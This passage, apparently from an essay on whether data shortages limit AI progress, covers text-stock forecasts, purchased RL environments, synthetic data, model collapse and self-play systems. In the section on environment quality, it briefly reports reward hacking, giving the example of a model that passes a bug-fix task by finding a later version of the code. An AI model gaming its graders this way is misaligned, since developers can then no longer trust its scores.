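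The table repeats the calculation with other inputs. The 3.7-fold rate comes from a more recent Epoch AI page on training datasets. The later starting point is 33 trillion tokens, the training set size that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reports for its largest model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The 1.7-fold rate is about how fast DeepSeek's training set has grown since late 2024.

| Starting point | Yearly growth | Stock of 100 trillion | Stock of 300 trillion | Stock of 1,000 trillion |
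|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, April 2024 | 2.4-fold | 2026 | 2027 | 2029 |
| Llama 3, April 2024 | 3.7-fold | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, mid-2026 | 2.4-fold | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, mid-2026 | 1.7-fold | 2028 | 2030 | 2032 |

When datasets grow this fast, finding more text doesn't delay the shortage by much. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed social media platforms hold about a quadrillion tokens in total, and that messaging apps hold about as many. Using all of it would delay the date when human text runs out by only about a year and a half, and would badly violate people's privacy. Paying people to write would add even less text. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

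### Small models use up text sooner

Overtraining, which means training a small model on extra text to save running costs, brings the crossing date forward. With a fixed amount of computation, the product of parameters and tokens stays the same, so using five times as many tokens per parameter multiplies the number of tokens by √5, or about 2.2. That equals eleven months of growth at 2.4-fold a year.

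This is why Villalobos and colleagues moved the crossing from 2028 to 2027 for models with five times the usual ratio. With a hundred times the usual ratio, each model needs ten times as much text, and the crossing comes in 2025. Their simple model of costs and revenues suggested that such extreme overtraining could sometimes be the most profitable choice. The Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters had about ten times the usual ratio.

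Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, which makes overtraining harder to define. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses 49 billion per token. Its training data comes to about 21 tokens per parameter if we count all of them, close to the Chinchilla ratio, and about 670 if we count only those used for each token.

### What happened to the 2022 forecast

In 2022, the researchers estimated that the world held 4.6 to 17 trillion words of high-quality text, such as books, news, scientific papers and carefully filtered web pages. Their middle estimates were that companies would use it up in 2024. They expected ordinary web text to last until at least 2030.

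Datasets then grew faster than Epoch had expected. The largest in 2022 had about 2 trillion words, and at the growth rate Epoch had found, the largest would have had roughly 9 trillion tokens by April 2025. The dataset Alibaba used for Qwen 3 that month had 36 trillion tokens, well above the top of Epoch's range for all high-quality text. Other models generated some of that text, but companies had still found far more usable human text than Epoch had forecast.

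The forecast failed mainly because it underestimated the supply. Villalobos and colleagues raised their estimate of good text about fivefold after later research found that carefully filtered web text can train a better model than curated collections of books and papers. They raised it by another factor of two to five because of the 2023 finding about repeated passes. Repetition is a gain in data efficiency, while better filtering, which mattered at least as much, mostly changed which text counted as good.

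In *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022), a summary of the original forecast, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues already called it "unrealistic" to assume no major innovations in data efficiency. After polling a few colleagues, they put only a 20% chance on a lack of data significantly slowing the growth of training computation by 2040. So the early exhaustion date described what would happen without such innovations, and they did not expect it to bring AI progress to a halt.

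### Training sets in 2026

Epoch does not seem to have published a new estimate of the stock since 2024, but some developers have published the size of their training sets. The largest published training set grew by a factor of 2.4 in the year from Llama 3 to Qwen 3, matching the trend. At that rate, it would have reached 86 trillion tokens by April 2026, but DeepSeek used 32 trillion and 33 trillion for its two V4 models. According to Recode China AI's *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up—GLM-5 and Qwen3.5 Did, and They Came to Win*, the Chinese company Z.ai increased its total from 23 trillion to 28.5 trillion for GLM-5.

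This looks like a slowdown, though only among developers that publish their totals. The leading American companies may use much more. Epoch AI lists 150 trillion tokens for gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025, but Epoch seems to have inferred that figure from the model's training computation. The model uses about 5 billion parameters for each token, and dividing Epoch's estimate of the computation by six times that number gives about 160 trillion tokens. Any computation that OpenAI used for RL would make this token estimate too high.

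Some prominent people think the text has already run out. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* quotes Elon Musk as saying that AI companies have exhausted all human data, and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever as saying that the world has reached "peak data." This sounds premature when a corpus of 36 trillion tokens is compared with the stock of 300 trillion, but that stock includes repeats. The corpus is already between a quarter and three-fifths the size of the 60 to 150 trillion tokens of unique text, and companies presumably took the best and most accessible text first.

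The quality of new web text is also a problem because more of it now comes from AI. The Decoder reports that DeepSeek filtered out web pages that looked mass-produced and put more weight on scientific papers, technical reports and text in many languages.

### Paying people to make data

Unlike web text, data for the later stages of training usually has to come from somebody who makes it for the purpose, as Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, explain. (This is the chip analyst Dylan Patel, not the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.) AI companies mainly pay for:

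- **Expert demonstrations:** A lawyer or doctor writes out a good answer, often with the reasoning behind it, and the model learns to imitate it.
- **Grading rubrics:** An expert lists what a good answer should contain, and another model uses the list to score attempts. This allows RL on work such as legal memos, which no test suite can check.
- **RL environments:** Engineers build a simulated workplace, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program, where the model can practise. Each task in it has instructions and a grader.

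For an Epoch newsletter, Barber and Denain asked 18 people at AI companies and environment startups what these things cost. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) gives prices for China, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports what recruiters offer experts.

| Purchase | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One RL task | $200–$2,000, rarely $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
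| Good copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Record of a user's actions in an app, China | 1,000–3,000 yuan (about $150–$440) | 虎嗅网 |
| Complete recording of a work task, China | About 10,000 yuan (about $1,500) | 虎嗅网 |
| An hour of an attorney's time | $400 | PYMNTS |

Spending on RL environments is large, but far below spending on computation. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had considered paying more than $1 billion for environments over twelve months. At the prices in the table, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. Barber and Denain compare that sum with the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI was likely to spend on computation for research and development in 2026. They also cite an estimate from Mechanize, a company that builds environments, that training on a single task uses about $2,400 of computation.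 A badly made task can therefore waste more money on computation than it cost to buy.

Mercor, one of the largest suppliers, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, which relays another report in The Information. About 91% came from companies that develop foundation models. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its experts, or roughly $410 million over those six months. At an average of $100 an hour, that would pay for about 4,000 people working full time. Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), says in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the company has more than five million experts in its network, so most of them must do very little of this work.

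The estimate of at least hundreds of experts for each skill comes from the Dwarkesh Podcast essay. It is a rough impression based on the industry's job listings, not a count, but the spending makes it plausible for the skills that companies care about most.

### How quickly people can build environments

Few figures on build times are public. Foody says the team at Deeptune, a startup that Mercor bought in 2026, spent two years recreating "hundreds of enterprise applications." If that means at least 200, the team finished an average of about two or more a week. It probably worked on many at once, so a single application could have taken much longer than a few days.

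Software tasks are faster to produce because AI can do most of the work. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a public project that started with 450,000 changes programmers had proposed to open-source code. A program kept the changes that fixed a clearly described problem and came with tests. A language model then worked out how to install each piece of software, and the program ran the tests before and after the fix. It accepted a task only if at least one test failed beforehand and all of those failed tests passed afterwards. This left 21,336 tasks, about 5% of the original changes. DeepSeek used 24,667 tasks from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to train an earlier model.

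Quality is harder to scale than quantity. Barber and Denain's interviewees worried most about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. For instance, a model asked to fix a bug might look up a later version of the code that contains the fix. Suppliers often need many rounds of corrections to prevent this, and several interviewees found it harder to manage experts and check their work than to recruit them. 虎嗅网 reports that Chinese AI companies have started measuring whether purchased data improves their models, and have blacklisted some suppliers. It also says that OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test, after finding serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined.

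### What a shortage of text would limit

A shortage of text limits how much companies can improve models by adding more of it. By the original Chinchilla constants, increasing a training set from 36 trillion tokens to 300 trillion would cut the error due to limited data from 0.066 to 0.036. After that, a company could still make the model larger. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this could improve the model as much as an up to hundredfold increase in computation would with unlimited text, before the gains level off. The Chinchilla formula gives a similar answer. An infinitely large model trained on 300 trillion tokens would match a well-balanced one trained on 8.5 times as much text. Training the latter would take about 50 times as much computation as training a well-balanced model on 300 trillion tokens.

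Automated researchers would mostly look for better methods, and their experiments don't use text up. To compare two learning methods fairly, they would normally train both on the same text. All the entrants in the NanoGPT Slowrun train on the same 100 million tokens, and Alibaba used 360,000 times as many for Qwen 3. If an experiment turns up a better method, the company can apply it to all the text it already has. A fixed stock of human text might eventually limit how far self-improvement can go, but it would not slow down the experiments. If self-improvement took only a year, the stock would grow little in that time anyway, by about 7% at the rate given in the 2022 forecast.

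RL tasks are different because they stop being useful as models improve. Once every attempt at a task succeeds, the model learns nothing more from it. People who spoke to Barber and Denain wanted a model to succeed at a new task at least 2–3% of the time, and one suggested dropping a task once the success rate reached about 70%. A company can keep using the same copy of a website, but each generation of models needs harder tasks to do in it. If human experts have to write those tasks, any progress that depends on the tasks can go only as fast as the experts write them, even if the company has plenty of text. So the speed of self-improvement depends more on whether AI can write and check its own harder tasks than on whether web text runs out in 2028 or 2032.

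## Synthetic text as a replacement for human text

AI companies already train on a lot of model-written text. According to *WRAP++* (2026), Microsoft's Phi-4 used 40% synthetic data in pretraining, and Nvidia's Nemotron-CC dataset has about 2 trillion synthetic tokens made from web pages. If models could keep producing useful text for training later models, the stock of human text would matter much less.

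Whether a model can teach its successor anything it hasn't already learned depends on what makes the synthetic text useful. There are four possibilities. Rewriting human text may expose patterns that ordinary training misses. A model can use extra computation to work out consequences of what it has already learned. A stronger model can supply knowledge that a weaker one lacks. Or a verifier can reject bad text, leaving text that is better than the model's usual output. Many methods combine several of these, so it is easy to credit the wrong one for an improvement.

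### Whether computation can create information

The data processing inequality seems to support the objection. This theorem implies that processing data cannot increase the information they carry about their source. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that standard information theory doesn't account for the computation needed to extract information. The rules of chess and a short learning algorithm are enough to reproduce AlphaZero, the program that learned superhuman chess by playing itself, so by the standard measures it learned almost nothing. But getting from the rules to good play takes an enormous amount of computation, so the result is new to a learner with limited computation.

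Finzi and colleagues tested this with cellular automata, rows of cells that repeatedly update by a fixed rule based on their neighbours. They trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 updates. Under rule 15, the model quickly learned to predict perfectly and picked up little structure. Under rule 30, the outcome looked random and the model learned nothing. Under rule 54, the model improved slowly and picked up a lot of structure. All three datasets took the same amount of computation to produce, so computation can create data worth learning from, but often doesn't.

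Synthetic text also can't supply missing facts about the world. No amount of work on a library from 2020 would reveal the result of an experiment run in 2024, so the objection stands for facts like that.

### Learning from how documents relate

Ordinary pretraining mostly treats documents as unrelated. It doesn't directly teach a model that a research paper and a program implementing it share an idea. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, tried to recover this unused structure in three steps:

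1. A small outside model converts each document into a list of numbers that represents its content, and a program pairs documents whose numbers are similar.
2. A language model that has already been through pretraining on these documents trains further, learning to write one document of a pair when given the other.
3. This model writes a new document for each of many randomly chosen real ones. A fresh model then trains on the real and synthetic text together.

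The researchers compared the result with a model trained on the same real text 20 times, and with one trained on far more real text. All the models in a comparison trained on the same total number of tokens. The table shows average accuracy on six question-answering tests.

| Model and total training tokens | Real tokens | Synthetic tokens | Accuracy with repetition | Gain from synthetic text | Gain from more real text | Share recovered |
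|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens | 10 billion | 75 billion | 47.7% | 2.3 points | 5.5 points | 42% |
| 3 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 50 billion | 125 billion | 55.4% | 0.8 points | 1.7 points | 49% |
| 6 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 50 billion | 250 billion | 58.3% | 1.3 points | 2.3 points | 58% |

Yang and colleagues summarise this as recovering up to 60% of the gain from 20 times as much unique data. But in the two larger runs, the comparison model had only 482 billion unique tokens, slightly less than ten times as many, because the researchers ran out of text without duplicates. The shortfall probably matters little, since in a smaller test, training twice on 200 billion tokens worked about as well as training once on 400 billion.

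More seriously, the method helped much less with predicting ordinary web text. On one held-out collection, it recovered 52% of the improvement in the smallest run but only 17% and 29% in the larger ones. The comparison also matches only training tokens, so it doesn't count the computation needed to write the synthetic text.

Still, this is good evidence that a model can learn something from its own data without a stronger teacher. The synthetic documents went beyond paraphrasing the originals. Given a forum post about coffeehouses in San Diego, the model wrote an essay about espresso machines and, in another attempt, a comparison of the city's coffee with New York's. The comparison also praised a café's baristas, whom the original post had called average. About 6.5% of the synthetic documents in the largest run and 15.1% in the smallest contained factual errors, compared with 1.8% of real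 documents.

### What a rewritten token is worth

Paraphrasing is simpler and more common. To compare it with repetition, Qin and colleagues added a "token effectiveness" function, η (eta), to the Chinchilla law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + η · D′)^β

D is the number of original tokens, and D′ is the number of repeated or paraphrased ones. If η is 1, each extra token is as good as a fresh one, and if η is 0, it is worthless. The researchers fitted η with

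η = (R\*/r) · (1 − e^(−r/R\*))

where r is D′/D. This is the formula for repeated text from Muennighoff and colleagues in another form, and R\* is again the most that the extra tokens can add, as a multiple of the original text. The earlier formula treated R\* as a constant, but here it depends on the size of the model and on how much text there is for each parameter:

R\* = K · (D/N)^ρ · N^σ

For repetition, the fit gave ln K = 10.93, ρ = −0.42 and σ = −0.41. For paraphrasing, it gave 30.50, −1.52 and −1.30. Because the exponents are negative, both ceilings fall as model size and the supply of text grow, and the paraphrasing ceiling falls much faster. The table applies these constants to models with 20 original tokens per parameter.

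| Parameters | Most that repetition can add | Most that paraphrasing can add |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 11 times the original text | 18 times |
| 600 million | 4 times | 0.7 times |
| 7 billion (extrapolated) | 1.5 times | 0.03 times |

For the 600-million-parameter model, each repeated token is worth 0.70 fresh tokens with three extra passes through the text, and 0.26 with fifteen. If the paraphrases are as long as the originals, each paraphrased token is worth 0.54 fresh tokens with one paraphrase per document, and 0.05 with fifteen.

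Paraphrasing would be nearly useless to frontier models if these results held for them, but that is a long extrapolation. When the researchers fitted the law to their two smallest model sizes and used it to predict the loss of the larger ones, the typical error was about 8%. At a loss of 3, that is 0.24, which is larger than the reduction in loss from many of these methods.

Other experiments also suggest that synthetic text can reduce the need for human text. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), Kim, Kotha and colleagues, the Stanford group that studied ensembling, had an outside model write 32 paraphrases of each document in a 200-million-token collection. This lowered the loss of a 300-million-parameter model from 3.55 to 3.41, equivalent to using 1.48 times as much real text. Splitting each document into pieces and inserting explanations of how each piece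 leads to the next raised that figure to 1.80 times. The improvement in loss was larger when they made the model five times bigger.

The two groups may disagree partly because they tested different degrees of data scarcity. Kim and colleagues had less than one token per parameter, and the formula from Qin and colleagues puts a much higher limit on the benefit of paraphrasing at that ratio. Kim and colleagues also repeated the real text alongside the paraphrases, while Qin and colleagues made a single pass through their data. Frontier developers usually have many tokens per parameter, so the pessimistic result from Qin and colleagues is closer to their situation, even though it comes from smaller models.

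Paraphrasing can improve training text as well as add to it. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) generated over a trillion tokens and found that web pages rewritten as tables, mathematics problems, lists of questions and answers, or tutorials made better training data than carefully selected web text.

### How much comes from the teacher

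In most of these experiments, a more capable model did the rewriting. Kim and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on about 75,000 times as much text as the small model. The small model might simply have been picking up information that Llama had learned in its own training.

Kim and colleagues give some reasons to doubt this. Their larger student model gained more than the smaller one, even though it was closer to its teacher and should have had less to learn from it. They also cite earlier work in which Llama 3.1 8B got better at recalling facts from a small body of text by training on paraphrases it had written itself.

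Their experiments with ensembles help distinguish the benefit of rewriting text from the benefit of extra computation. In self-distillation, a model writes text without any source document, and a new model of the same design trains on it. This improves a single model, but an unlimited ensemble of self-distilled models would reach an estimated loss of 3.32, compared with 3.31 for an ensemble of ordinary models. So self-distillation seems to offer only what a company could get by using the computation for ensembling. Paraphrasing lowered the ensemble's estimated minimum loss by at least 0.12, so it added something more than computation. That could be unused structure in the documents or knowledge from Llama, and the experiment can't fully separate the two.

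### Checking the rewritten text

A verifier can add information without writing any text. If it accepts one attempt in 16, learning which attempt it accepted supplies 4 bits that the writer did not have. In general, a verifier that accepts a fraction p of attempts supplies log₂(1/p) bits per accepted attempt, provided its judgements are right.

Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, measured how much such checks help with rewriting. They used RL to train a one-billion-parameter rewriter, rewarding it for writing clearly, staying faithful to the source document, and producing text that the model in training had not yet learned. They then trained a 400-million-parameter model on 800 million real tokens and the rewritten versions. Matching its score with fresh text would take 5.2 times as much text as matching the score of a model trained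 by repeating the real tokens. Without the RL, the same rewriter achieved a ratio of only 2.1, and removing just the reward for faithfulness had the same effect. RL raised the share of the rewriter's questions and answers that were faithful to their source documents from 35% to 96%.

In two larger experiments, using models with 1.1 billion and 2 billion parameters, those trained on synthetic text scored higher on average than those trained on an equal amount of fresh text. That average may overstate the benefit of synthetic text. The models trained on it did worse at HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues, so some of their advantage on other tests may come from practice with questions and answers.

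Checking a rewrite against its source prevents the rewriter from adding errors, but it can't confirm anything the source leaves out. New discoveries need a different verifier, such as a proof checker or an experiment.

### Patterns with no human content

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, used no human text for the first stage of training. Their data came from grids of 12 by 12 cells, each with one of ten values. A tiny neural network with random parameters determined how each cell changed in response to its neighbours. Every sequence of grids used a new network, so a model had to work out the rule from the earlier grids instead of memorising a single rule. This is a form of in-context learning.

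The model trained on 164 million tokens of these grids and then on 9 billion tokens of web text. Lee and colleagues compared it with a model whose first stage used 1.6 billion tokens of web text instead. The model that began with grids reached a perplexity about 5% lower (a reduction of 0.05 in the loss) and learned 1.4 times as fast. But the grids made up only about 2% of its training data, so they did not replace human text.

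The advantage may also come from weak baselines. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, reproduced one of the experiments and found a 5.4% improvement. When they changed the size of the random numbers that represent each token at the start of training, the model without grids improved by 9% and the grids no longer helped. They also found that resetting the optimiser (the program that adjusts the parameters) between two stages of training on web text makes the web text look less useful. Lee and colleagues' comparison included such a reset.

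When Stern and colleagues held total computation fixed, training partly on grids never beat training only on human text, even when they had just 100 million tokens of text and training only on text meant repeating it. Grids did help when they were added to the training on human text, if there were only 50 or 100 million tokens of it, amounts that a child might hear. The benefit had disappeared by a billion tokens. So artificial patterns may teach a model some of the general skills that it would otherwise need human text to learn, but they don't seem to help a model that already has plenty of text.

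### Model collapse

In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), rare events vanished and the models' behaviour became much narrower. Researchers call this model collapse, and people often cite it as proof that AI cannot learn from its own output.

Part of the cause is sampling. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a rare disease, and a model learns that rate perfectly. If it writes 1,000 documents for its successor, there is a 37% chance that none mentions the disease. No later model in the series can then learn about it. Other errors accumulate too, because each model learns from data that contains its predecessors' mistakes. For a simple bell curve, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives a minimum expected error that at first grows with the square of the number of generations.

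This result occurs only when each generation's synthetic text replaces the human text. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, but reports that keeping the real data and adding to it reduces the problem. A company can easily keep its human text, so the 2024 experiment mostly describes an avoidable mistake. Yu and Xiong found that keeping synthetic text from earlier rounds also helps. Discarding it reduced their gain from 5.2-fold to 2.8-fold.

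It is less clear how much human data a company needs. *The Deterministic Horizon* argues that even 1% changes the outcome, while *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that small fixed shares are not enough and that earlier work underestimated the amount needed. *Context Collapse* describes a theoretical result in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. Companies have trained successful models on far more synthetic data than that, so the theory probably doesn't apply to human documents that a model rewrites and a filter then checks. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) notes that existing guarantees of stability also come from restricted settings, usually with a growing supply of real data.

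### A model trained only on synthetic text

The French company Pleias has tested how well a final model performs when trained only on synthetic text. *It's All Training* (2026) describes how the company turned about 80 million tokens of text, taken from 58,698 Wikipedia articles, into almost 80 billion tokens of questions, answers and worked reasoning.

Pleias trained a model with 600 million parameters on 158 billion tokens from this collection, counting repeats. It came within 5 points of Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B on multiple-choice tests and within 1 point on open-ended ones, although Qwen had trained on more than 200 times as many tokens. Pleias then trained the same design on Wikipedia and on educational documents, using the same amount of computation. Those models scored 11 to 17 points lower, even after extra training on how to answer questions.

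The model's knowledge was mostly limited to subjects the articles covered. Pleias tested a larger model trained on the same collection. On subjects from the articles, it declined to answer 20% of the time, and 82% of the checkable facts in its answers were right. On other subjects, it declined 67% of the time, and 62% of the checkable facts were right. A similar model trained on web text declined 7% of the time on those other subjects, and 81% of its checkable facts were right.

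Human data also came in through the teacher models, which had been trained on trillions of tokens of mostly human text. Google's Gemma 3, with 12 billion parameters, wrote the questions, and the model that wrote the answers had learned from a frontier model. This is therefore a very efficient way to pass on abilities that another model already has, but it provides little evidence about whether the best model in the world could improve the same way.

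### What works without a stronger teacher

A company with the best model has no better one to learn from. It can still use that model to teach smaller ones, which would let it run more automated researchers on the same hardware. To build a better model, it has to rely on unused structure in existing data, extra computation and verifiers.

Unused structure in existing text would still help. Yang and colleagues used it without a teacher, and Kim and colleagues cite several reports that increasing the size of the rewriting model stops helping beyond a certain point, so paraphrasing does not seem to need a very capable model. But any fixed text contains a limited amount of structure, and the ceilings Qin and colleagues found suggest that large models with plenty of text have less to gain.

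Extra computation can produce better training data, because a model that thinks about a problem for longer often finds a better answer, which its successor can learn from. Without a check, the successor also learns the model's mistakes. Verifiers therefore seem to be the most durable of the four sources, since they keep adding information after the model has extracted what it can from human text. But they help only where someone can build a reliable verifier, which is also the main constraint on producing data with RL.

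Synthetic text might be most useful to automated researchers for learning to use the methods they invent, because they could write the missing tutorials themselves. Pleias turned about 93 million tokens of telecommunications text into 460 million tokens of training material, and its model's score on one telecommunications test rose from 41.6% to 56.7%. A new method would start with much less text than that, and Pleias had stronger models to help. But if the method is a piece of software, the automated researchers can run every example in the tutorials and discard those that fail. They would then need more computation to make up for the shortage of human explanations, but they would not have to wait for people to write more.

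## Learning from self-play and simulated experience

A verifier helps most when an AI system can use it millions of times, quickly and with little compute. Board games allow this, and the best-known system to become superhuman without any human data learned by playing them. Whether AI research could work the same way depends on how closely it resembles a board game.

### How AlphaZero learned without human games

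DeepMind's program AlphaZero taught itself chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, starting from random play. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a neural network that takes in a position and produces a probability for each move and a forecast of the result. The program improves this network by repeating three steps:

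1. Before each move, it searches ahead with 800 simulations. It favours moves that the network rates highly and moves it has not yet tried much. The moves it explores most are usually better than the network's first guess.
2. It chooses moves for both sides in this way until the game ends. The rules then give the result, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
3. It trains the network to forecast that result and to choose the moves that the search preferred.

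The training reduces this error:

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the actual result and v is the network's forecast, so the first term penalises bad forecasts. In the second term, π is the share of the search that went to each move and p is the probability the network gave that move, so the term is smallest when the two match. The last term keeps the parameters, θ, small, much like the weight decay in the fixed-text experiments, and c sets its strength.

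The loop works because the network plays better with search than without it, so search can serve as a stronger teacher. A company that already has the best language model otherwise lacks one. Once the network has learned to pick good moves without search, the next search starts from better guesses and finds even better moves. The actual game results keep the network's mistakes from building up.

AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours of training, or about 1,400 a second. It also trained on 24 million games of shogi and 21 million of Go. In chess, it overtook Stockfish, a champion program, after four hours, and in a 100-game match at the end of training it won 28 games and drew the rest. A person who played ten games a day for thirty years would play about 110,000, so AlphaZero played about 400 times as many.

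That inefficiency didn't matter, for three reasons. AlphaZero had the rules of each game, so it could compute exactly what position a move would lead to. Simulation was very fast, at 40 milliseconds for each chess move. And the result of each game was unambiguous, so nobody had to judge who had played well.

### Why AlphaStar still needed people

The strategy video game StarCraft II seems to meet these conditions too. Its software applies the rules exactly and determines the result of every match, and thousands of copies can run at once. But DeepMind's StarCraft program, AlphaStar, relied heavily on games played by people.

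In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained AlphaStar to imitate the players in 971,000 recorded matches. This alone put it above 84% of ranked human players. Twelve agents then played in a league for 44 days, each running 16,000 matches at a time, and the final version ranked above 99.8% of players. For an earlier version, DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports up to 200 years of play per agent in two weeks. Knoche estimates that the final version used 18 years of human play and 13,300 years of self-play.

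The human games helped the agents find strategies they would probably never have found by chance. An agent that fights well with ground units will play worse when it starts building aircraft, until it has learned a long series of new steps. Ordinary trial and error will therefore push it back to ground units. Vinyals and colleagues rewarded their agents for following strategies from human matches and penalised them for straying too far from human play. They describe the human data as critical to the result.

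An agent learning from self-play can also cycle through strategies without improving. This can happen when strategy A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, and the agent plays only against its latest version. The league prevented this by keeping old versions as opponents and adding agents trained to find weaknesses in the main ones. It produced almost 900 distinct players.

AlphaStar did not search ahead as AlphaZero did, partly because much of what the opponent does in StarCraft is hidden, so a different method might have needed less human help. But exact rules, simulation that takes little compute, and a definite result were not enough for AlphaStar to learn without that help. The learner also needs to be able to get from poor play to good play in small steps, most of which improve its results.

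### Two hours of Atari

Playing millions of games is impractical for a robot, or for any other system that has to practise at the speed of the real world. A world model can reduce the real practice a system needs by letting it practise on its own predictions.

In *EfficientZero V2*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a program on about two hours of play in each of 26 Atari video games. The program compresses the screen into a set of numbers and learns to predict how they will change after each action and what reward will follow. It then uses these predictions to search ahead, as AlphaZero does with the real rules. It also uses its latest model to compute better training targets from old experience. Early in training, when the model is still poor, the program relies more on rewards it actually received.

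On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 1, the program's mean score was 2.43 and its median was 1.29. It beat the human score in 15 of the 26 games. The table shows some of its best and worst results.

| Game | Random play | Human | EfficientZero V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 400.1 |
| Demon Attack | 152 | 1,971 | 22,774 |
| Asterix | 210 | 8,503 | 61,810 |
| Alien | 228 | 7,128 | 1,558 |
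| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 1,974 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 100 |
| Freeway | 0 | 29.6 | 0 |

The median is a better guide than the mean, because Breakout and Demon Attack account for well over a third of the mean. Knoche points out that the program's big wins are mostly in fast games with frequent rewards, and that it does badly where rewards are rare or a player has to explore a large area systematically. In Freeway, random play never scores a point, and a program that never scores has no rewards to learn from. People have a better idea of what to try, as the experiments with redrawn games showed.

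Better methods scored much higher with the same two hours of play. MuZero, an earlier program that also learned a world model, had a mean score of 0.56. The first EfficientZero raised this to 1.95, which Wang and colleagues attribute to training the model's predictions to match what happened next. Programs can also use limited experience well without a world model. BBF, which has a larger network and reuses its old experience more often, had a mean of 2.25, though its median was only 0.92.

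### Minecraft diamonds from recordings

A system can also learn a simulator entirely from recordings. The usual test is finding diamonds in the video game Minecraft, which requires gathering materials and making a series of better tools. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes agents that found diamonds without human data within 100 million steps of live play, or about 1,400 hours at Minecraft's normal speed of 20 steps a second.

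In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained an agent, Dreamer 4, without any live play. It learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, nearly a year of eight-hour days. It first learned to predict the next video frames from the player's actions. It then learned to imitate those actions and to recognise when a player had completed a task, such as making a pickaxe. Finally, it practised inside its own predictions. Starting from a moment in a recording, it chose actions, predicted what would follow, and learned from the predicted rewards.

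Hafner and colleagues then tested the agent in the real game, in 1,000 episodes of an hour each. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of episodes, an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found diamonds in about seven episodes (0.7%). An agent that started from Google's Gemma 3 model and only imitated the recordings made an iron pickaxe 11% of the time. OpenAI's earlier agent, VPT, imitated 270,000 hours of video and rarely got beyond making sticks. So practice in a learned simulator made much better use of the recordings than imitation did, but the agent still played far worse than an experienced player.

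The simulator's memory covers only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason. But when a person tried 16 tasks in the simulator, such as building a wall or riding a boat, 14 worked, compared with five in the best rival simulator.

The model learned mostly from watching video rather than from records of which keys the players pressed. Hafner and colleagues trained one version on all the video but only 100 hours of recorded actions. It kept 85% of the benefit of having all the actions on one measure of prediction quality, and 100% on another. They trained another version with actions only from Minecraft's ordinary world. It still kept about 80% of the benefit in two stranger worlds, one with lava and one with black towers, that it had seen only in video. But when they also left out the video of the lava world, its predictions there were poor.

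### Whether imagined games count

Byrnes also extends his objection to replayed and imagined experience to cover AlphaZero. He imagines a follow-up study showing that AlphaZero needed only 100 games to learn the rules and could have played the other 40 million "in its head." He would find that interesting but still consider the 40 million games very important for understanding how AlphaZero learned. When another reader suggested that people might run similar simulations unconsciously and much faster than real time, Byrnes said he did not find this plausible.

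Byrnes concedes that such methods help when data is limited. For self-improvement, that matters more than his objection, because an AI company doesn't need its system to learn as a person does, and only real experience has to be collected from the world. His 40 million imagined games would require no new data, but they would still use a meaningful amount of computation during a software intelligence explosion.

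### How many attempts RL needs

Language models do most of their RL practice in real environments rather than learned simulators. In code and mathematics, the real environment usually takes less compute to run and gives more accurate results. A test suite can check a program in seconds, so there is little point in training a large network to guess the outcome.

A common form of RL scores a batch of attempts at the same problem, then reinforces the attempts that score above the batch's average and discourages those that score below it. The model therefore learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, because every score then equals the average.

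If the model succeeds on a fraction p of its attempts, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

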